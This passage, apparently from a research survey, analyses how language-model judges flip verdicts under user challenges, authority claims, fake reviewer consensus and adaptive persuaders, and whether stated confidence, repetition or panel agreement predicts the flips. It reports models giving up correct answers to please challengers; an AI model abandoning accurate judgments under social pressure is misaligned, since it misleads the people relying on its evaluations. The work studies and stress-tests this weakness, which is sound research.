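Dutta and Moharir also compared the judges' explanations before and after a flip. The average overlap was 0.23 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap, and in 37% of cases it was below 0.20. They take this as a sign that the judges were rationalizing a change they had already made rather than correcting a mistake. This is weak evidence, because a judge that had found a real mistake would also need a new explanation. A better test would be whether the new explanation identifies a flaw in the old one, and Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring judges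 to identify such a flaw before they change a verdict.

### Challenges that ignore the judge's verdict

In the main test, every flip was also a move toward the response the challenger favoured, so it's impossible to tell whether the judge was following the challenger or changing its verdict simply because it had been challenged. Dutta and Moharir ran a second protocol to separate the two explanations. They chose the favoured response independently of the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges supported the response the judge had already picked.

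| | Challenge always opposed the verdict | Favoured response chosen independently |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts flipped, all challenges | 49% | 19.4% |
| Verdicts flipped, authority | 74% | 31.7% |
| Agreement with people before a challenge | 67% | 63.7% |
| Agreement with people after authority | 48% | 60.5% |
| Average fall in confidence with a flip | 4.9 points | 6.6 points |

The second protocol flipped 19.4% of verdicts, but the net movement toward the favoured response was −0.018, or slightly away from it. If we assume that the verdicts after a neutral follow-up were the same as the baseline verdicts, we can work out how many flips went each way. Let t be the share of all verdicts that flipped toward the favoured response and s the share that flipped away from it:

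$$t+s=0.194,\qquad t-s=-0.018$$

This gives t = 0.088 and s = 0.106, so 8.8% of verdicts flipped toward the favoured response and 10.6% flipped away.

After the neutral follow-up, 51.3% of verdicts already matched the response that the challenger would favour. The judges flipped about 21% of these verdicts when the challenger supported them (10.6 out of 51.3) and about 18% of the verdicts that the challenger opposed (8.8 out of 48.7). They were roughly as likely to abandon a verdict when the challenger agreed with it as when the challenger disagreed.

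A Bayesian reasoner would not do this, because agreement should never cause a switch. In the latitude experiment, Gemma almost never switched after an adviser agreed. The judges may have taken any pointed follow-up as a sign that they had made a mistake, whichever response it favoured. If so, they flipped mostly without weighing the challenger's opinion against their own confidence, so there is less reason to expect confidence to predict the flips.

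Dutta and Moharir counted 116 flips in this protocol, which implies about 600 challenges and a standard error of at least 1.8 points on the near-zero net movement. A true net movement of a point or two toward the favoured response is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

The second protocol also shows that the 49% flip rate applies when a challenger knows the verdict and argues against it, and isn't a general rate for these judges. Such challenges are fairly common. Students who appeal a grade nearly always want a higher one, and a company whose chatbot loses a comparison has no reason to dispute the comparisons it won. For a judge exposed to people like these, the first protocol is more relevant. But it can't show that a challenger could steer the judge to any verdict they liked, and the second protocol produced no evidence of that.

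The change in targets can't fully explain the drop in the flip rate. Challenges opposed 48.7% of verdicts. If they had flipped 49% of those, as before, that alone would have been 24% of all verdicts, but only 19.4% flipped for any reason. Something else must have differed, perhaps the wording of the challenges or the particular verdicts being challenged.

The protocol also affects how much the challenges change a leaderboard. Dutta and Moharir compared the rankings of the systems that wrote the responses before and after the challenges, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In the first protocol, tau was 0.50, meaning that 7 of the 28 pairs among eight entries swapped order. Two of those entries were pooled labels rather than single systems, and the effect was smaller without them. In the second protocol, the overall ranking of six systems didn't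 change, but for evidence-based challenges alone tau was 0.73, meaning that 2 of the 15 pairs swapped order.

### Pairs on which the judges disagreed

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini initially agreed on 83 of the 100 pairs. In the first protocol, 43% of verdicts on those pairs flipped, compared with 75% on the 17 pairs where the judges disagreed. The difference is probably real despite the small size of the second group, because it is about 2.7 standard errors from zero even if we count each pair as a single observation.

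Every verdict came with a confidence of at least 70, but some were much easier to change than others. Comparing two judges' verdicts helped to identify the easily changed ones. *Jagged Judges* also found agreement informative, using nine judges.

Sending every pair on which the judges disagreed to a person would still miss most of the flips. The judges agreed on so many pairs that those pairs account for nearly three-quarters of all flips in the first protocol.

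*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found a difference of similar size when it measured uncertainty by how evenly a model's repeated answers were split. On 240 short moral stories, a mildly worded opposing opinion moved verdicts about 40 percentage points more when the model's answers were divided than when they were all the same. The gap was about 37 points when the challenge disputed the verdict without offering an alternative.

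### The same argument as a rebuttal and in a comparison

A judge may change its verdict because of the counterargument's content or because a user is objecting. One way to tell these apart is to show the model the same argument without presenting it as a user's objection. Kim and Khashabi (2025) did this in *Challenging the Evaluator* with eight models and multiple-choice questions from five datasets covering common sense, logic, medicine and a range of academic subjects.

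Each model first answered a question and explained its reasoning. For the counterargument, the researchers used the reasoning of another model that had reached a different answer. They chose the cases so that the first model was right about half the time. When it was wrong, the counterargument always supported the right answer.

In one condition, the user replied with the counterargument and the model had to choose a final answer. In the other, the same model saw the question and both answers together in a new conversation and had to decide which was correct. The second condition is an ordinary pairwise judging task, except that the judge wrote one of the two answers. The table shows how often each model chose the counterargument and how often it gave up a correct answer.

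| Model | Chose it as a rebuttal | Chose it side by side | Gave up a right answer, rebuttal | Gave up a right answer, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
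| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |

On average, models chose the counterargument 56.1% of the time when it was presented as a rebuttal and 43.6% of the time in a side-by-side comparison. The overall difference was statistically significant for every model except DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-4o mini chose the counterargument more often in the side-by-side comparison. GPT-4o mini is also one of Dutta and Moharir's two judges, so we can't assume that the flips in their study came from the conversational setting.

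Averaged over the eight models, rebuttals corrected 66% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for side-by-side comparisons. But models also gave up 45% of their right answers after a rebuttal, compared with 31% after a side-by-side comparison. The net effect depends on how often the model is right initially. At 50% accuracy, as in this experiment, final accuracy differs by only about two points between the two conditions. If the same rates held for a judge that started at 80% accuracy, and someone disputed all of its verdicts, it would end at about 57% after rebuttals and 66% after side-by-side comparisons.

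The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of a user's objection. The rebuttal prompt required the model to reply with only a final letter, while the comparison prompt told it to analyse both lines of reasoning first. Some of the comparison prompt's advantage may come from that analysis.

Kim and Khashabi also varied the rebuttal. When it contained only the alternative answer and no reasoning, models adopted that answer 24.1% of the time if the rebuttal was formally worded and 84.5% of the time if a user casually asserted it. For GPT-4o mini, the rates were 4.2% and 71.0%. The effect of wording could therefore easily be large enough to explain the gap between Dutta and Moharir's two protocols.

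Kim and Khashabi didn't measure confidence, but their result still bears on it. Both rebuttals followed the same initial answers to the same questions, so GPT-4o mini's confidence in those answers was the same in both cases and can't explain the jump from 4% to 71%. Confidence recorded before a challenge can at best rank verdicts by how likely they are to flip under one particular kind of challenge. A confidence threshold that works for formal objections might be useless against a casual user who sounds sure.

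The content of the argument also mattered. In a sample of 319 cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the quality of the original reasoning and the rebuttal on a 25-point scale. On average, the original reasoning scored 2.6 points higher than the rebuttal when models kept their answer and 0.9 points lower when they switched. In every condition, models were also more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. They evidently had some ability to recognize a better argument, but a confident assertion could often make them switch anyway.

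### Whether newer judges behave the same way

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and Dutta and Moharir caution that other models may behave differently. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* suggests they do, although its models judged moral stories rather than chatbot responses. Claude Opus 5's answers barely changed under either of the two objections the study compared most closely, even on stories where its repeated answers were split. When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 5's answers shifted by 92 percentage points on the ten stories where it was most divided.

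We also cannot rank models by a single flip rate. GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points when a user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 5 points when a user mildly disputed its answer without offering another. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 points in the first case and 22 in the second. Across ten models, the correlation between rankings on the two challenges was about zero. A judge that resists one kind of objection may therefore be easily moved by the other. Dutta and Moharir's 49% is an average over challenges that may also differ in this way.

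The study found that on arithmetic problems, one model recomputed its answers under pressure and corrected its mistakes, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work.

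## Repeated persuasion, and the effect of asking a model how sure it is

Dutta and Moharir recorded each judge's confidence once before and once after a challenge. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Belief Systems?*, tracked confidence through conversations with four persuasive messages. They also ran the same conversations without asking for confidence, which shows whether asking changes how a model behaves. Their models answered yes/no questions and didn't judge anyone's work, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges.

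### Four messages against a correct answer

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and five open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They drew questions from BoolQ (general facts), PubMedQA (biomedical research) and LatentHatred (implicit hate speech). They kept the 1,236 questions on which GPT-4o-mini gave its answer a token probability of at least 95%, and used them for every model.

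After a model answered correctly, the first message simply asserted the opposite. The next three messages either repeated that claim or argued for it. GPT-4o wrote the arguments, which appealed to logic, a credible source or emotion, and it was allowed to make up facts. For example, cradle cap can make a baby's hair fall out, but one emotional message asked the model to imagine a parent's relief at knowing it can't.

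After each message, the researchers asked the question again and left the reply out of the conversation so it couldn't influence later answers. In one set of runs the model gave only its answer, and in the other it added a confidence score from 0 to 5. Every message argued for a wrong answer, so every flip was harmful, and a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly.

A high token probability protected some answers better than others. The researchers chose only questions on which GPT-4o-mini's token probability was at least 95%. Without the confidence request, these messages still made it give up 12% of its correct answers about hate speech, 16% about general facts and 57% about medicine. In the latitude experiment, Gemma's switch rate fell steeply as its token-probability confidence rose. The medical result suggests that the confidence a model needs to resist persuasion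 depends heavily on the subject.

### Initial confidence and the timing of a flip

The table shows the average confidence that models stated before the first message, grouped by when the answer flipped.

| Model | Flipped at message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 | Never flipped | Share that never flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.20 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 4.56 | 65% |
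| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.36 | 4.06 | 3.74 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.22 | 4.50 | 4.42 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.57 | 4.86 | 4.88 | 4.98 | 4.91 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.01 | 3.99 | 3.97 | 3.59 | 2.85 | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.64 | 4.61 | 4.63 | 30% |

In four of the six models, initial confidence was 0.33 to 0.53 points higher for answers that held to the end than for answers that flipped at the first message. When Huang and colleagues grouped answers by initial confidence, they found that confidence declined gradually for answers that started at 4 or 5, but often fell close to zero by the second message for those that started between 1 and 3. They conclude that initial confidence predicts vulnerability. The two smaller Llama and Qwen models don't fit this conclusion, because their answers that held to the end started with lower confidence than those that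 flipped at the first message.

Even where the averages differ in the expected direction, the groups overlap too much for confidence to sort individual answers well. The averages alone are enough to show this. If a share s of a group starts above 4, the group's average can be no higher than

$$5s+4(1-s)=4+s$$

so s must be at least the average minus 4. Llama 3.3 70B's flipped answers started at an average of 4.31, which means that at least 31% of them, or about 940 answers, started above 4. Only 621 of its answers never flipped. Even if all 621 started above 4, about 60% of the answers above that threshold flipped. The same calculation gives at least 51% for Mistral 7B. For GPT-4o-mini it gives only 8%, so a threshold of 4 could have worked reasonably well for that model.

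Some of the differences between groups may also reflect the subject of the questions. When Qwen 2.5 7B gave confidence scores, it kept 53% of its correct answers about general facts under the plain messages, but only 5% of those about hate speech. If it also tended to state higher confidence about hate speech, confident answers would flip more often in the combined data, even if confidence made no difference within either subject. GPT-4o-mini flipped most often on medical questions, so if it was also less sure about medicine, it would show the expected link between low confidence and flipping for the same reason. Averages for each subject would help separate the effect of confidence from that of subject.

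### Falling confidence as a warning

GPT-4o-mini's confidence in answers that flipped at the fourth message had fallen from 4.34 to 3.90 by the third, while its confidence in answers that never flipped stayed near 4.5 throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that confidence could therefore serve as an early indicator of vulnerability to persuasion.

Most flips came too early for a decline in confidence to predict them. Across the six models, 62% happened at the first message, which stated the opposite claim without giving any argument for it.

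For the remaining flips, we can compare the change in confidence after the first message between answers that flipped at the second message and answers that never flipped. GPT-4o-mini's confidence fell by 0.37 in the first group and 0.04 in the second. Qwen 2.5 72B's fell by 0.25 in the first group and rose by 0.09 in the second. But Llama 3.2 3B's fell by almost the same amount in both (0.93 and 0.95), and Mistral 7B's fell slightly more in answers that never flipped. In the other two models, confidence rose in both groups. A fall in confidence therefore clearly distinguished answers that were about to flip in only two of the six models.

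Models could also be very confident in their new, incorrect answers. When Llama 3.3 70B flipped at the second message, its average confidence was 4.50 in the original answer and 4.76 in the wrong one that replaced it.

### How asking for confidence changes the answers

Psychologists have found that people tend to hold a belief more firmly after stating their confidence in it. Huang and colleagues tested whether the same is true of language models. The next table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that models kept through all four messages, first without a confidence request and then with one. Each figure averages the plain messages and six variations. Some variations included a note that the speaker was the model's supervisor, or a system prompt that gave the model low self-esteem.

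| Model | General facts | Medicine | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.6 → 55.3 | 38.3 → 31.5 | 84.9 → 61.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3 → 10.9 | 4.7 → 6.0 | 8.9 → 25.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.3 → 24.0 | 7.4 → 8.6 | 7.8 → 7.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.7 → 38.6 | 15.3 → 32.7 | 63.6 → 48.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.4 → 54.5 | 26.5 → 25.5 | 62.0 → 9.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 → 56.3 | 27.8 → 13.8 | 23.9 → 9.7 |

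Asking models how confident they were lowered robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, though one of those falls was only 0.1 points. Across all 18, robustness fell by about 7 points on average, but individual results ranged from a fall of 53 points to a rise of 20.

The variations account for much of the effect. With the plain messages alone, robustness fell in 10 of the 18 combinations. The average drop across all 18 was less than 4 points, and most of it came from Qwen 2.5 7B's sharp fall on hate speech. On general facts, asking GPT-4o-mini for its confidence barely changed its robustness under the plain messages, from 84.0% to 83.0%, but cut it from 82.6% to 40.1% when the speaker was a supervisor.

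Huang and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Asking for confidence may expose and amplify a model's uncertainty, models may lack the mental process that strengthens people's beliefs, or producing a score may interfere with whatever keeps an answer stable. They also suggest that training on human feedback teaches models to express plausible confidence without making their answers consistent.

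The lack of a human-like process could explain why asking for a confidence score doesn't help, but not why it does harm. Asking may amplify the model's uncertainty, but that uncertainty could not have built up from one score to the next, because the researchers left the replies containing scores out of the conversation. Interference within each reply fits the procedure better. None of these explanations accounts for Mistral 7B, which kept about twice as many of its correct answers about facts and medicine when it had to give a score.

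The cause may be more general than confidence, since any added instruction changes the prompt and models may react differently to the change. A comparison with a prompt that asks for an unrelated number would help test this.

### Measuring confidence without disturbing the verdict

Asking for confidence can make a model easier to persuade, which complicates any experiment that measures confidence and susceptibility in the same conversation. Dutta and Moharir asked their judges for confidence before appealing to authority. One of their two judges was GPT-4o-mini, which became much easier to persuade when Huang and colleagues combined a confidence request with a supervisor's authority. Some of the flips in Dutta and Moharir's experiment might therefore not have happened without the confidence request. We can't estimate how many, because the effect of the combination varied so much between subject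 areas. On medical questions, the request lowered GPT-4o-mini's robustness to the supervisor by only 3 points.

If a pipeline always asks its judge for confidence, researchers should test the judge with that request included. Otherwise, they can ask for confidence in one copy of the conversation and challenge the verdict in another copy that never mentions confidence. They would need to exclude cases where the two copies start with different verdicts, since the confidence score would then describe a verdict that nobody challenged. Token probabilities, where available, avoid the problem because reading them adds nothing to the prompt. Huang and colleagues likewise recommend monitoring uncertainty separately from generating answers.

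Instructing a model to keep its correct answers can offset much of the harm from asking how confident it is. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-4o-mini's robustness was 60.1% without a confidence request and 46.0% with one. When the system prompt told it to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments, these figures rose to 95.0% and 90.3%, shrinking the gap from 14 points to 5. But the arguments in this experiment were always wrong, and a judge with the same instruction might also reject a valid correction.

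### Rising confidence in debates

Opposition can also raise stated confidence. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates between ten models on six policy motions. Each model gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one it privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. The average bet rose from 72.9 after the opening speech, which the models wrote before seeing the other side's case, to 77.7 after the rebuttal and 83.3 after the final speech.

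Only one side can win a debate, so if both debaters are well calibrated, their bets should add up to about 100. By the end, the two bets totaled about 167 on average, and both sides bet at least 75 in 61.7% of the debates. If a motion is easier to oppose than to defend, that should lower one side's bet as much as it raises the other's. This comparison doesn't require knowing who won, which helps because the AI judges that Prasad and Nguyen used sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates.

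The researchers then had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable. Bets still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When they also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, bets started at 50.0 and rose to 57.1. When they prompted models to consider why their opponent might win, the rise shrank to about 3 points.

The debaters' bets on winning differ from a judge's confidence in its verdict, because the debaters had to defend a side and a judge can change its mind. Still, the debates suggest that stated confidence can follow a model's commitment to a position rather than the evidence for it, which fits Kumaran's finding about commitment and abstention. Similarly, when Llama 3.3 70B kept its answer under persuasion, its average confidence rose from 4.55 to 4.73 over the four messages. A judge may therefore become more confident during a dispute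 without having found a better reason for its verdict.

### A strong initial view in legal judges

Some judges might be harder to persuade than others because their initial views are stronger. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, provide indirect evidence from 20 model configurations that decided 15 difficult legal cases. They measured how often each model repeated its most common decision in a case when it saw only the facts, and how often it changed its decision after reading an argument for the other side. They didn't ask the models how confident they were.

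Consistency was a poor predictor of how often an individual model would switch its decision when given an opposing argument. Qwen3 32B in its thinking mode repeated its usual decision 94% of the time but switched after 93% of the opposing arguments. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning was about as consistent, at 93%, but switched after only 17% of them. Across the 20 configurations, more consistent models tended to switch less, with a correlation of about −0.55. But many of these configurations were different settings of the same model, and a comparison between models can't show whether a given judge's firmer verdicts are harder to change.

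A judge can also seem hard to persuade because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. When both sides presented arguments, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the judge least affected by which side had the stronger advocate. Yet reversing the order of the arguments changed 58% of its decisions, and a one-sided argument changed 82%. Suttle and Lillis think its decisions were partly random. The larger models that resisted persuasion in both settings were probably relying more on their own judgment.

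## Repetition and agreement between judges as alternative signals

Suttle and Lillis used consistency to compare judges, but a developer could also use it to choose which of a judge's verdicts to check. *Jagged Judges* tests both consistency and agreement between different judges for this purpose. Neither signal requires a judge to report its confidence.

### From trivial changes to an adaptive persuader

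The nine judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They worked on seven classification problems: three about whether a chatbot's response was safe, and one each about toxic text, AI-written text, hedging in political answers and refusal to answer political questions. Each problem was run on both a two-way and a five-point scale, which made 14 judging tasks.

The mildest changes were the repeats, random strings and reordered arguments mentioned earlier, which altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Four scripted challenges were stronger. The first only asked whether the judge was sure. The second argued for the opposite verdict, the third attributed such an argument to an expert with 15 years of experience, and the fourth claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed with the judge. The researchers kept up each challenge for ten turns. They also tried mixing the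 four in random order, and having another language model read the conversation and write each new challenge.

Any change of verdict on the two-way scale counts as a flip, while a five-point score has to move at least two points. A two-point move does not always cross the midpoint, although the researchers describe the two as equivalent. For example, a move from 5 to 3 counts as a flip but only reaches the midpoint, which means undecided.

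The table shows the flip rates for the challenges, averaged over all nine judges.

| Challenge | Two-way, turn 1 | Two-way, turn 10 | Five-point, turn 1 | Five-point, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Three reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Random mix of the four | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
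| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The study's headline figures are higher than most of these. It reports that judges flipped 25% to 71% of the time under scripted pressure and 62% to 91% of the time with an adaptive persuader, depending on the task. The first range matches only the three-reviewer challenge on the two-way scale. Across all the scripted challenges and both scales, the task averages start at 2%. The second range apparently counts a verdict as flipped if any of three persuader models changed it. The table's figures of 54.5% and 44.5% are probably averages over the three persuaders, so they are better estimates of how often one persistent opponent would change a verdict.

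On the five datasets that have correct labels, between 56% and 63% of flips were harmful for the scripted challenges and 70% were harmful for the adaptive persuader. If 43.5% of two-way verdicts flip and 60% of those flips are harmful, accuracy falls by about 9 points. With the adaptive persuader's figures, it falls by about 22 points.

The researchers conclude that the judges' tendency to defer outweighs accurate reassessment. The share of flips that are harmful can't establish this without the judges' initial accuracy. If a judge is right 60% of the time and flips at random, 60% of its flips will also be harmful.

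The researchers chose borderline items for most of the datasets, since verdicts on obvious cases would rarely flip. To measure the effect of this selection, they repeated one two-way safety task on 100 unselected items. Flip rates under the scripted challenges fell from 18–29% to 12–20%, but the rate for the adaptive persuader barely changed, at 70.3% compared with 69.7%. Because they tested only one task this way, we can't apply the same correction to the others. Selection also can't explain the high flip rates on AI-written text, because the researchers balanced human and AI authors there but didn't filter for difficulty.

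### Consistent judges can be easy to persuade

Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent judge under trivial changes, which altered 2% of its verdicts. But it changed its verdict 44% of the time under sustained pressure, more often than most of the other judges. The next table orders all nine judges by how often an exact repeat changed their verdicts. The last column averages the six kinds of ten-turn challenge.

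| Judge | Reasoning | Changed on repeat | Changed under challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | off | 1.1% | 49% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | off | 2.1% | 49% |
| Grok-4.1 | off | 3.1% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 3.7% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | off | 4.6% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | on | 5.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 6.1% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | off | 6.4% | 30% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | on | 11.7% | 19% |

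Opus's figure here is above 44%, probably because this column counts a success by any of the three adaptive persuaders.

The less consistent judges were generally harder to persuade. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.73, which is the opposite of what Suttle and Lillis found across their legal judges. Reasoning may explain much of this correlation. The three judges that reasoned before answering were the most resistant to persuasion, and they were among the four whose verdicts changed most on a repeat. A judge that writes out new reasoning each time has more chances to reach a different verdict, and it may also examine a challenge more carefully. Among the six judges without reasoning, the correlation is only about −0.31, which means little with so few judges.

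None of this tells us whether a particular judge's inconsistent verdicts are the ones most likely to flip. These invented figures show how the two comparisons can point in opposite directions:

| | Share of verdicts that repeat | Flip rate if the verdict repeats | Flip rate if it doesn't | Overall flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 98% | 48% | 90% | 49% |
| Judge 2 | 88% | 12% | 60% | 18% |

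Judge 1 is more consistent than the other judge but much easier to persuade, so the choice between them should rest on overall flip rates rather than consistency. For both judges, though, a verdict that changes on a repeat is far more likely to flip under a challenge, so consistency could still help identify a judge's weaker verdicts.

### Predicting which items flip

*Jagged Judges* compared three signals for each item: the size of the majority among the nine baseline verdicts, agreement across exact repeats, and whether the verdict stayed the same when the order of the arguments changed. It calculated the rank correlation between each signal and the items' flip rates separately for each task and type of challenge, so differences between subjects can't create the correlations, whereas they could in the experiment by Huang and colleagues.

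The average absolute correlation with flips was 0.59 for majority size, 0.42 for repetition and 0.37 for swapped order. Larger majorities were associated with fewer flips in all 84 combinations of task and challenge, although the correlation ranged from −0.01 to −0.86.

To see how useful correlations of this size are, suppose each signal and the flip rate follow a joint normal distribution. The second column below shows how often the signal would correctly identify which of two random items has the more easily changed verdict. The third shows how many of the 20% of items with the most easily changed verdicts a developer would find by checking the 20% that the signal ranks as least stable.

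| Signal | Correct choice between two items | Share of the most easily changed fifth found |
|---|---|---|
| Majority size (0.59) | 71% | 50% |
| Repetition (0.42) | 64% | 40% |
| Swapped order (0.37) | 63% | 37% |
| No information | 50% | 20% |

So majority size would help a developer with a limited budget choose which items humans should review, but checking only the lowest-ranked fifth would still miss half of the most fragile items. The ranking is also coarse, because when nine judges choose between two verdicts, the majority can only range from five to nine, and many items tie. A correlation also describes only the order of the items, so even unanimous verdicts could have a high flip rate when the persuader is good enough.

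Majority size predicted flips about equally well for every kind of challenge, with average correlations between 0.57 and 0.65. This is helpful because different challenges often flipped different items. Flips after "Are you sure?" correlated at only 0.36 with flips after the three reviewers' disagreement.

The comparison may understate how well repetition predicts flips. The researchers repeated the question at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it, and on every task verdicts changed at an average rate of 9% or less. Most verdicts therefore looked perfectly consistent, so repetition could do little to distinguish those that would flip from those that wouldn't. Repeating the question at a higher temperature, as Tian and colleagues did, might predict flips better. It would also suit a developer who has only one judge.

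The size of the judges' majority may predict flips mainly because some questions are ambiguous. Ambiguity would split the judges at the start and also give a challenger plausible arguments for either side. We can test this on one of the safety datasets, because three people had labelled each item. When the challenge was disagreement from the three reviewers, two-way verdicts flipped 37.0% of the time on items that had divided the human labellers and 26.6% on items where they were unanimous. The gap was similar on the five-point scale, at 50.8% and 40.1%.

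Ambiguity doesn't fully explain the flips, since many verdicts flipped even when all three people agreed. But to the extent that it does, a small majority is a sign of a hard question rather than a weakness in one judge's verdict. Replacing the judge might then help little, and a flip may be less worrying because the correct label is in doubt.

The correlation also combines judges in the majority with those outside it. If eight judges call a response safe and one calls it unsafe, a challenge pushes the lone dissenter toward the answer everyone else gave. We might expect that judge to flip most easily, and a developer would want to know whether it does, but an item's overall flip rate doesn't show this. The same problem applies to Dutta and Moharir's two judges, whose flip rate was 75% on pairs where they disagreed and 43% where they agreed.

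### How these signals compare with confidence

*Jagged Judges* didn't measure stated confidence. Under the prompts in its appendices, the judge gives a verdict or a score, sometimes with a short explanation, but never says how sure it is. The finding that majority size is the best predictor therefore applies only to the three signals the paper compared. The closest measure to stated confidence is the five-point scale for AI-written text, which runs from "definitely human-written" through "uncertain" to "definitely AI-generated". Comparing flip rates across starting scores on that task would be a simple test of whether verdicts with words like "definitely" are harder to change.

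Apparently nobody has compared stated confidence, repetition and majority size on the same challenged verdicts. The closest comparisons either test predictions of correctness instead of flips or use a different kind of confidence.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers. They used small Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual and mathematical questions. Their main measure was *resolution*, which shows how far accuracy varies between groups of answers with different confidence:

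$$\text{resolution}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{N}\,(acc_k-acc)^2$$

Here n_k is the number of answers in group k, acc_k is their accuracy, and acc is the accuracy over all N answers. Resolution is zero if every group is equally accurate. On 842 questions, the models were right 28% of the time, so the highest possible resolution was about 0.20. Stated confidence reached a resolution of 0.032 and agreement among samples reached 0.064, so agreement was about twice as informative, although it had the larger calibration error.

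Ghosh and colleagues also found that stated confidence depended heavily on how they asked for it. Scores from 0 to 100 had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with choices among five verbal labels, such as "certain" or "mostly guessing". With models this small, changing the confidence question could change the result of a comparison between stated confidence and any other signal.

Repetition is a much weaker signal of correctness when a model nearly always gives the same answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that in 77% of GPT-4.1's results on hard science questions, the model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate, and its consistency was a better guide to correctness.

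*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) provides the best evidence about judges changing their verdicts. It studies typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Those probabilities are closer to token-probability confidence than to stated confidence. Eight of these models compared pairs of responses before and after an addition or change that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred the worse response. The researchers also sent each original prompt twice as a neutral control.

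Across most of the tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Each 0.1 increase in probability roughly halved the odds of a flip. Repetition could not have separated the easily flipped verdicts from the stable ones this way, because six of the eight models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on one of the two sets of questions. All eight were still biased by at least three of the twelve tests. One model that repeated every verdict changed 26% of them after a claim about what most people prefer.

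The two exceptions were rewriting the better response in an emotional tone and adding a fake citation to it. Both changes flipped even verdicts to which the judge had assigned a high probability. The emotional rewriting lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of these rewrites may also have made the response less clear, which would be a legitimate reason to change the verdict. Nobody in the experiment argued with the judges after they had decided.

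The same prompts tended to flip the verdicts of both typed decision models and ordinary language-model judges. Lukassen and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups in how easily each prompt flipped a verdict. This supports the idea that much of what majority size measures is a property of the item, not the judge. A judge's confidence may partly reflect the same property, so combining the two signals might add less than their separate correlations suggest.

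### What a large majority can miss

Asking several judges can reveal disagreements that don't show up in one judge's repeated verdicts or stated confidence. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, judges were 86% consistent with themselves at a temperature of 1, but different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time.

Averaging the judges' confidence can also hide such disagreements. Suppose one judge gives A a probability of 0.95 and another gives B a probability of 0.95. Each is 5% uncertain, so their average uncertainty is 5%, even though their verdicts are opposite. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes this flaw in a common measure of a panel's uncertainty. A developer can avoid it by averaging the two probabilities for A, 0.95 and 0.05, before calculating uncertainty. The result is 0.5, which shows that the panel is split.

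A large majority is weaker evidence that the verdict is correct, because judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

$$k_{\text{effective}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\phi}$$

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are worth only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a different panel of ten judges was worth about 3.5 independent ones. Shared model families, prompt styles or training seeds didn't explain the overlap, so choosing a more varied panel may not remove it.

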